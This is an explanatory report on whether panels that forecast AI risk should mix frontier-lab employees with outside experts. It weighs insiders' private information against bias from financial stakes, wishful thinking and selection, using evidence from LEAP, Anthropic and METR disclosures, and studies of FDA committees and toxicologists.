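# Should panels that forecast AI risk mix frontier lab insiders with outsiders?

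## What AI risk panels do and who counts as an insider

An AI risk panel is a group of people whom a government, research institute or company asks for numerical estimates of how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and how likely they are to cause a disaster. Organisers rely on the panel's judgement because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, whereas an insurer can estimate next year's house fires from last year's.

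In May and June 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, estimated how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute contrasts those figures with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who by its account sees a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is the more extreme outcome, so anyone who accepts Amodei's figure must think the panel's is far too low, probably by a factor of more than ten.

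Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, can see the company's unreleased models and its plans, but the company also has a large stake in what people believe about AI. Whoever sets up the next panel has to decide whether to include him or the engineers who work for him.

Who sits on the panel matters because estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves, and a lab's employees may know things about AI capabilities that nobody else on the panel does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of the same catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%.

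AI companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of systemic risk any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Participants at one meeting of the signatories considered combining the companies' estimates into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. If only company staff produced those estimates, the result would be a panel with no outsiders.

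### Three formats

In a **Delphi study**, members answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and members may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took 272 experts through three such rounds. The method produces a group judgement that members have had a chance to challenge, and a written record of why they disagree, but it doesn't show who was right unless the organisers check later. Alon and colleagues counted 13 Delphi studies of AI futures between 2014 and 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

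In a **forecasting tournament**, people give probabilities for events, and the organisers score each person's accuracy once the outcomes are known. For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, some of them specialists in the risks and some of them proven forecasters, and asked them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 near-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Questions about 2100 can't be scored for decades.

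**Expert elicitation** is the broadest of these terms and covers any structured procedure for getting numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from experts. Strictly speaking, a Delphi study is an elicitation in rounds. The organisers might ask each expert for three figures: a low one that the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the medians of the experts' three figures for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%. The three figures give a spread for each expert, and the organisers can merge these spreads into one pooled forecast. The organisers also have to choose how many experts to ask, how to word the task and how to merge the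 answers. Baret, Révai and colleagues work through these choices in a chapter on the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills.

Organisers often mix the formats. LEAP, for example, asks for ranges, as in a classic expert elicitation, scores people, as in a tournament, and publishes results that let members compare themselves with the group.

### How a forecast gets its score

The Brier score is the standard measure of forecast accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

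- Ana said 80% and the event happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Ben said 30% for the same event: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. Her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. This matters for a panel with lab staff on it, because anyone who shades a forecast for commercial reasons can expect a worse score. That may not deter a forecaster whose shares are worth more than the prize. Murphy and colleagues also point out that large rewards for the top performers can tempt people to give more extreme forecasts than they believe.

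Ranges need a different scoring rule. At the 25th percentile, for example, LEAP's rule penalises an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. Forecasters again do best by stating what they believe.

Scoring helps little with forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe by 2050. A forecaster who said 2% scores 0.0004 and one who said 25% scores 0.0625, and both beat the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. One question isn't enough to tell which of them was the better judge. Organisers therefore have to score members on nearer, more ordinary events and hope that the skill carries over. Murphy and colleagues include questions that resolve within months, partly to study how short-run accuracy relates to long-run beliefs.

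### Who is inside and who is outside

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An insider is someone who currently works for one and has access to its unpublished information. Everyone else on a panel is an outsider. These definitions are simple enough to put in an invitation letter, but people within each group differ a good deal.

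Company leaders know the budget, the release schedule and the results reported to them. They also speak for the company in public, so it would be awkward for them to give a panel one forecast and investors another. The technical staff who build and train the models see results first-hand, though perhaps only their own team's. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards, so they may hear about failures that never become public. Some of them presumably took the job because they were already worried about the risk. A panel that includes "someone from the labs" could get a person from any of these groups, and each group would bring different knowledge and leanings.

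Some people whom the definition counts as outsiders still have ties to a lab. A researcher who left a lab last month still has nearly all her inside knowledge, though it goes out of date quickly in this field. She may also still own shares and be bound by a confidentiality agreement. An investor with no access to unpublished results has a stake but no special knowledge, which is about the least useful combination for a panel. An academic whose grant or computing time comes from a lab has a similar but weaker tie. In cases like these, the organiser needs to know what unpublished information the person can see, how old it is, and what they stand to gain, and a yes-or-no label leaves this out.

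Outsiders vary just as much. Academics, mostly computer scientists and economists, know the published research and can often speak more freely than lab employees. Subject specialists, such as virologists or computer security experts, may know little about language models but a lot about the steps between a capable model and actual harm. Superforecasters have a measured record of very accurate forecasts. In LEAP, they either placed in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or have a strong record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions, so their skill at forecasting AI needs to be tested separately.

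Independent evaluators, who test models they did not build, are the outsiders most likely to hold inside information. In a LEAP survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR, an independent evaluator. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on May 8 METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone at METR who had seen that result a week earlier would have known most of the answer while other forecasters were guessing, yet would count as an outsider because METR is not a frontier lab.

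AI models are now candidates for risk panels too. Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has published risk forecasts from a group of four leading models. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The models are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. They have no financial stake in a lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic trained all four.

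Treating these groups as one hides differences in how their forecasts go wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters were the most likely to underestimate progress, AI experts were less likely to, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

### LEAP, a panel that mixes them

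LEAP is a useful case because it covers nearly all these groups and its organisers have published their methods in detail. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

| Group | Members | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
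| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | about 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

Murphy and colleagues recruited the experts from lists of people who had written highly cited papers, staff of the AI companies that had raised the most money, and researchers at policy institutes. They also let members nominate others, and asked each to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, to avoid a panel of friends. Members get five or six questions about once a month. On top of the flat fee, the organisers offer prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. The tenth survey closed on July 7, 2026. Its questions, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, were about benefits such as longer lives.

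Organisers set a rule in advance for deciding the right answer to each question. This helps keep members who agree about the world from giving different forecasts because they read the question differently. But the organisers still had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms after forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways. Definitions also affect the probabilities that forecasters give. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and their experts gave far higher probabilities.

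When no outside data will exist to resolve a question, LEAP can ask its own members to judge the outcome. For example, the answer to its question about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work, depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists. For such questions, the choice of members affects both the forecast and the judgment of whether it was correct.

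LEAP's "industry" group is broader than this report's definition of insiders. Only 20 of its 76 members, about 6% of all LEAP's experts, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 qualify under a looser test that includes smaller model developers and heavily funded AI start-ups. People at the leading labs made up 18% of the original invitation list but only 8% of those who answered the first survey, so the organisers weighted their answers up to 16%, roughly doubling each person's influence. Weighting corrects the proportions, but the lab employees who did not answer may hold different views from those who did. The small gaps that Murphy and colleagues found between industry and the other expert groups are therefore weak evidence about insiders.

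Some members also decline to answer questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but it means the panel loses their forecasts on the questions they know most about. An organiser who wants lab staff for their knowledge has to find out beforehand which questions they will be free to answer.

The case for mixing insiders and outsiders depends on the relative size of three things a lab employee brings to a panel: private information, bias and correlated errors. Private information is relevant facts that people inside a lab know but have not published, and it is the reason to invite insiders at all. Bias is error that leans the same way on average, so adding more people of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together because they read the same results or trust the same colleagues, and they make a panel of twenty much less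 informative than twenty independent opinions. Outsiders also have biases and correlated errors.

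## Estimating how much insiders know that outsiders do not

Before inviting lab staff for their private information, an organiser needs some idea of how much they have. Nobody has measured this directly, but in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026), who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, guesses that a job at a frontier lab would be worth about 2.5 months of foresight to him.

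### The crystal ball test

Shlegeris compares taking a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, where he would see what its staff see, with owning a crystal ball that shows him everything about AI that he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months, rumours included. He would be indifferent between the two if *n* were 2.5. The median view among lab employees he has asked is similar.

This is one person's guess. He isn't very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey. The guess is also specific to him, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears things that sound like leaks, so he already knows some of what he would learn in the job. An economist or superforecaster who follows AI through the news would presumably gain more than 2.5 months. He also asked what would help him make AI go well, which isn't the same as forecasting accurately. For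 example, knowing how a lab shapes its model's character could help a safety researcher a great deal but hardly help someone predict a benchmark score.

Lab employees know about their own company but have to wait for news of its competitors, though some labs are good at tracking rumours about each other. Companies also keep some projects from their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and Shlegeris himself does not.

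### What employees know

Shlegeris thinks inside knowledge matters most in safety practice, one of three areas he considers. Lab staff know far more than outsiders about how companies train current models to behave, which problems come up, and how the companies fix them and prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, because the labs have published very little about how they do it. Staff also learn how their managers react to bad news about a model. This may be the most relevant private information for a panel estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which depends partly on how well companies would handle a dangerous model. But while some employees told Shlegeris that this information had moderately changed their view of the risk that models will pursue goals their makers never intended, others said it had made no great difference.

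He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before it released the model. It kept o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas, secret from at least November 2023 until September 2024. During those periods, OpenAI's staff should have beaten almost any outsider on questions about what the best models could do.

Shlegeris thinks such long gaps are less likely now, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training them. Even when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders can also misjudge models, including their own. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including staff at American labs.

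Shlegeris thinks secret algorithms have mattered least. Models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, which suggests that the closed labs have few important secret methods. He concedes that the gap is smaller than it would otherwise be, because open developers probably trained their models partly on the output of closed ones. One exception was the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, so knowing them early would have helped a forecaster predict how good a model a given budget could produce. OpenAI was also secretive about training models to reason step by step and, by Shlegeris's account, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it.

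He expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the short term and then perhaps grow a great deal. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, the company will feel less pressure to release its best models and may keep them for its own use. Rumours might also become rarer. Companies are selling more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the models underneath. Reporting laws counteract these trends, such as California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

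### Checking the number against late 2026

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had published enough internal data for a rough check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included three unreleased models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the figures. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. One internal model reached 181.8 in September and another reached 186.3 in November, and Anthropic had released neither by early December. Its staff had therefore had a stronger model than the public for at least two months, which fits Shlegeris's guess.

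A month of foresight now covers more progress than it used to. The scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic's internal models gained the same 10.5 points between August and November 2026. If a point means roughly the same at both ends of the scale, 2.5 months of foresight covered about 3 points of progress then and covers about 9 now.

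Some secrets lasted far longer than 2.5 months. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. OpenAI's researchers could have known this for years, while outsiders had to guess.

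It is less clear that seeing the loss would have made anyone a better forecaster. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measured gains in what the models can do have not sped up nearly as much, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about why. An insider who relied on the loss curve alone might have overestimated how quickly capabilities would improve.

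Knowing how fast a lab is improving may be more useful than knowing about its latest model. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of Anthropic's measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. *When AI builds itself* reports internal data showing that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Anyone who saw such numbers rise before the company published them had a strong clue that progress was speeding up.

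METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check much of the reasoning, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

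The result surprised well-connected outsiders. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked with Shlegeris at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their dates within days. Previously, the one who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all put its likely arrival in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

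That is a much bigger shift than 2.5 months of foresight would suggest. If a quantity drifts like a random walk, the variance of a forecast grows in proportion to the time left. An outsider's forecast *T* months ahead has a variance proportional to *T*, while the forecast of an insider who can see 2.5 months ahead has a variance proportional to *T* − 2.5. The insider's typical error is therefore √((*T* − 2.5)/*T*) times the outsider's. It is about 24% smaller for an outcome six months away, 5% smaller for one two years away, and less than 0.5% smaller for one at the end of 2050.

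An error about the speed of progress, by contrast, grows over time until the forecaster corrects it. A forecaster who believes progress is running at half its true pace will be six months behind after a year and a year behind after two. So an insider's knowledge of the latest test scores matters less in longer-range forecasts, while her knowledge of whether AI is speeding up research matters more.

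Outsiders already had most of this information. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had disclosed in August that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, though by less than double, and that its private estimate was just under double. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had also published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before he wrote. Many outsiders didn't act on this information, perhaps because the company has a financial stake in how fast people think it is moving. Much of what METR added was confirmation by people outside the company who had seen the data.

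Even people with access can disagree about what the data mean. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Tadepalli puts the share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments, which produces some of the extra progress.

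A panel should also not treat employees' impressions as data. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used a model provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research showing that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

### How a hidden number spoils a forecast

Kaplan also wrote in Anthropic's December disclosures that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

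Outside forecasters commonly split AI progress into computing power (*C*) and algorithmic efficiency (*A*), which is how much each unit of computing power achieves. The product, *E* = *C* × *A*, is called effective compute. Forecasters can judge *E* roughly from how capable the models are, and they estimate *C* from chip purchases and spending. They can't observe *A*, so they infer it by dividing *E* by *C*. If they overestimate *C*, they therefore underestimate *A*.

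Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows 24-fold in a year. An outsider believes that computing power grew sixfold and infers that algorithms became four times as efficient. In fact, computing power only doubled and algorithms became 12 times as efficient. If a chip shortage then stops computing power from growing for a year, the outsider will forecast fourfold progress when the true trend implies twelvefold progress. Someone who credits too much past progress to chips will therefore expect a chip shortage to slow AI more than it will.

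The error matters less if it is the same factor every year. An estimate that is always three times too high still gives the right growth rate, because the factor cancels. Kaplan's figures show that the levels were too high, but they don't prove that the growth rates were wrong. He does say that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, so forecasters who attributed most of that growth to computing power should revise their models.

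The levels themselves also affect forecasts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for frontier models. A panel member who thinks that dangerous models need more computing power than that will expect few organisations to have them and smaller developers to catch up too late. Soon after the disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. But one reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

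An Anthropic employee on a panel could have corrected this input only for Claude. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, but it has no access to their training data, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sometimes outsiders also don't know how a lab measures its progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more computing power. This is less likely because some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, but how much less likely depends on how labs measure algorithmic progress. Davidson has to guess that they measure it every few months, and he asks them to publish the data.

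### Intelligence analysts and the appeal of secrets

The closest tested parallel to lab insiders and outsiders comes from American intelligence. In the early 2010s, a US intelligence research agency ran the forecasting tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Volunteers in the tournament used public information, while intelligence analysts, who could also read classified material, forecast on their own prediction market. In 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, based on a leak, that the best volunteers were about 30% more accurate than the analysts.

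The 30% figure is too weak to prove that secrets don't help, though people often quote it as proof. Much of the data is still classified, so nobody outside the agencies can check the figure, although the agencies have never denied it. The tournament's questions ranged widely while analysts specialise, so an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The analysts chose which questions to answer, so some may have stuck to their own field, but others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

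The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. A classified prediction market can admit few traders, and markets with little trading tend to be less accurate than a well-designed statistical pool of individual forecasts, the method the volunteers' organisers used. Part of the 30% may therefore come from the method of combination. The rest is weak evidence that classified access doesn't guarantee better forecasts of world events. It is even weaker evidence about lab staff forecasting their own lab, because an analyst has to predict what a foreign government will do, whereas a lab employee may have seen the release schedule.

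There is better evidence that people overrate secret information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, people judged documents that supposedly came from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret. The researchers explained in a New York Times essay, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret*, that they used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should step in to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries.

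The text was the same whatever the label, so better content can't explain the higher rating. The experiments don't measure how much this effect worsens forecasts, and none involved AI. Secrets can also deserve extra weight. According to a summary of the paper on the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013), secret information is sometimes better, particularly in strategic contexts. Still, the same effect could occur on a panel that includes lab staff. An employee may lean too heavily on an internal result because few people have seen it, and other members may defer to her because they can't see it.

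### Where private information should help

An insider's knowledge is therefore more useful for some questions than for others. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has tested lab staff against outsiders on all four types of question. A question about catastrophe usually combines several types, because the answer depends on how capable models become, who gets hold of them, and how well everyone else responds.

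| Question type | Example | Help from private information | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's next model | Will the lab's next release beat a given benchmark score by March? | Much, for that lab's own staff; little or none for staff elsewhere | They may already have the score and know the release plan |
| Industry-wide capability | What will the best public model score in two years? | A little; more if staff know how fast AI is speeding up research | Each employee sees mainly one lab, and a lead of a few months fades over longer periods |
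| Misuse | Will criminals use AI in a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by 2028? | A little | Staff know how well their safeguards work, but attackers can use other models, and the damage depends on the victims' defences |
| Effects on society | What share of work hours will AI assist in 2030? | Almost none | Employers, customers and lawmakers decide this, and even ChatGPT's makers failed to foresee how the public would receive it |

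## Judging how jobs, money and selection skew forecasts

A lab employee may know more than other panel members and still give a worse forecast because her position biases it. She may own shares whose value depends on AI's success. She may want her field to succeed regardless of what it pays her. The lab may have attracted people who already shared certain beliefs, and only some of them will agree to join a panel. She may also be free to express only a view that differs from her own.

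An organiser needs to tell these four mechanisms apart because they call for different remedies. Selling all her shares would remove the employee's financial stake but not the beliefs that led her to the lab. Anonymity might let her speak more freely but wouldn't change what she thinks. The best measurements of these effects come from other fields, mainly drug regulation, toxicology and energy.

### Financial stakes

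The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside scientists to vote on whether it should approve a drug. Members have to declare their ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare members' votes with their financial interests.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the records of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict. At the 76 meetings where votes on a specific product could be analysed, excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result.

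They also compared members within the same meeting. Members with any declared tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of the members without ties voted yes, about 66% of those with ties would too. This estimate comes from only 23 meetings, because meetings with a unanimous vote or no conflicted members provide no information about the difference.

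Simple self-interest doesn't explain the pattern very well. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would usually prefer it to fail. For members with ties to the maker itself, the ratio was 0.74, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39, so the data don't establish an effect in either direction. The reason may be that people who work with drug companies think well of new drugs in general. If so, the cause is selection or outlook, and banning shareholdings in the maker would do little about it.

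A larger dataset gives clearer evidence that money affects votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug tended to vote in its favor, while members who also had ties to other companies did not, according to RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation. RAPS was covering a later paper that took the opposite view, so the question is not settled. If the distinction holds, lab employees are in the riskier group, because their salary and shares come from one company. Consultants who advise several labs may be less of a concern.

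These studies probably understate the effect of a stake as large as a lab employee's. At the time of the 2006 study, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. An engineer who has spent several years at a frontier lab could easily exceed both limits.

Even if financial ties have a small effect on average, they can have a large one in a close vote. In 2005 an FDA committee considered three COX-2 painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Critics cite this meeting because the gap was so large, which makes it a poor guide to the typical case.

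As AI companies go public in 2026, their employees' shares will have a daily market price. But one anonymous forecast among hundreds won't move a share price, so an employee would gain no money by skewing hers. She has more reason to skew it if the panel publishes names or reports lab staff as a separate group, because investors and regulators may read the results. Otherwise, owning shares probably affects her forecast mostly through wishful thinking.

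### Wishful thinking about one's own field

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies in *Desirability bias in foresight*. They found that panel members gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted than to ones they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to developments they didn't want. The effect shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. They warn that decisions may suffer when all the experts on a panel want the same thing, as the staff of one company might. They also propose a procedure for estimating afterwards how much desirability affected the answers. An organiser planning such a check should ask members how desirable each outcome would be, as well as how likely.

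Specialists may be especially prone to this. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses two large Delphi studies of future technology, one German (1993) and one Austrian (1998). Experts who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were more optimistic about it. Among those with the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than academics or officials, particularly about whether an innovation would become reality and who would lead in exploiting it. Tichy blames the experts' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it. He recommends panels with a mix of affiliations and levels of expertise.

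Academics were the most optimistic group in one study of nuclear power costs. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building a reactor in 2030, excluding interest. After adjustment for reactor type, the expert's region and the level of public research spending, industry experts expected costs about 32% higher than academics did, and experts in public institutions about 14% higher. The authors read these percentages directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion raises the industry figure to about 37%.

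Their explanation for why industry experts expected higher costs than academics is that people in industry think about labour, materials, licensing and permits, while academics are further from those problems. American experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, possibly because Europe had built plants more recently and seen their budgets overrun.

So working in an industry doesn't always make people more hopeful about it. Without outcomes to check against, nobody can tell from these two studies which group was more accurate, but they suggest that optimism depends on which difficulties people have met in their own work. Lab staff have met many of the difficulties of training a model, but perhaps few of those that a hospital or a court faces in using one. It would be reasonable to worry more about over-optimism in their forecasts of how fast other industries will adopt AI than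 in their forecasts of training problems.

Employers may also affect how confident experts are in their forecasts. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, gathered 19 elicitations with 215 experts on the 2030 costs of five energy technologies, and could use 16 of the elicitations. They measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles divided by the median. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. The difference did not appear in the earlier study of nuclear costs alone.

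A narrower range isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone with private information should be more certain. It is a problem if outcomes fall outside the range more often than they should, which an organiser can only learn by scoring past answers. Interview format affected the width of ranges more than employer did. Experts who answered in person gave ranges about 33% wider than those who answered by post or online. If a panel interviews its academics and emails its lab staff, it could mistake the effect of format for a difference between the two groups.

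### Selection into a lab and onto a panel

The best-known evidence that experts' judgements differ by employer comes from surveys of toxicologists. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, collected answers about chemical risk from 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Those in industry thought chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did. Researchers repeated the survey in Canada, where 150 of 490 society members replied (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*), and in Britain, where 312 of 857 did (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*).

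All three surveys included the statement that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

The gap was much smaller in Canada and Britain than in the original American study, but it ran the same way each time.

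The surveys also included a statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning cancer. In Canada, 68.2% of industry toxicologists agreed, almost the same as in universities (71.7%) and government (68.4%). When the statement was about a study that had found cancer, agreement was 26 points lower in industry but only 13 lower in universities and 12 in government. In Britain it was 22 points lower in industry, 15 lower in government, and slightly higher in universities. Someone who thinks animals are a poor guide to humans should doubt both statements, but the industry toxicologists doubted animal tests mainly when the tests had found a danger, a result that could cost a chemical company money.

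The surveys can't show that industry jobs changed the toxicologists' opinions, because the industry and academic groups also differed in other ways. In Canada, industry toxicologists had more experience with human subjects and product testing, while academics worked more with animals and cell cultures. Women rated most risks higher than men did, and in Britain they made up 38.1% of the academics who replied but 22.9% of the industry toxicologists. Both papers say further research would have to separate the effect of employer from these other differences. Some toxicologists may also have taken industry jobs because they already thought most chemicals were safe.

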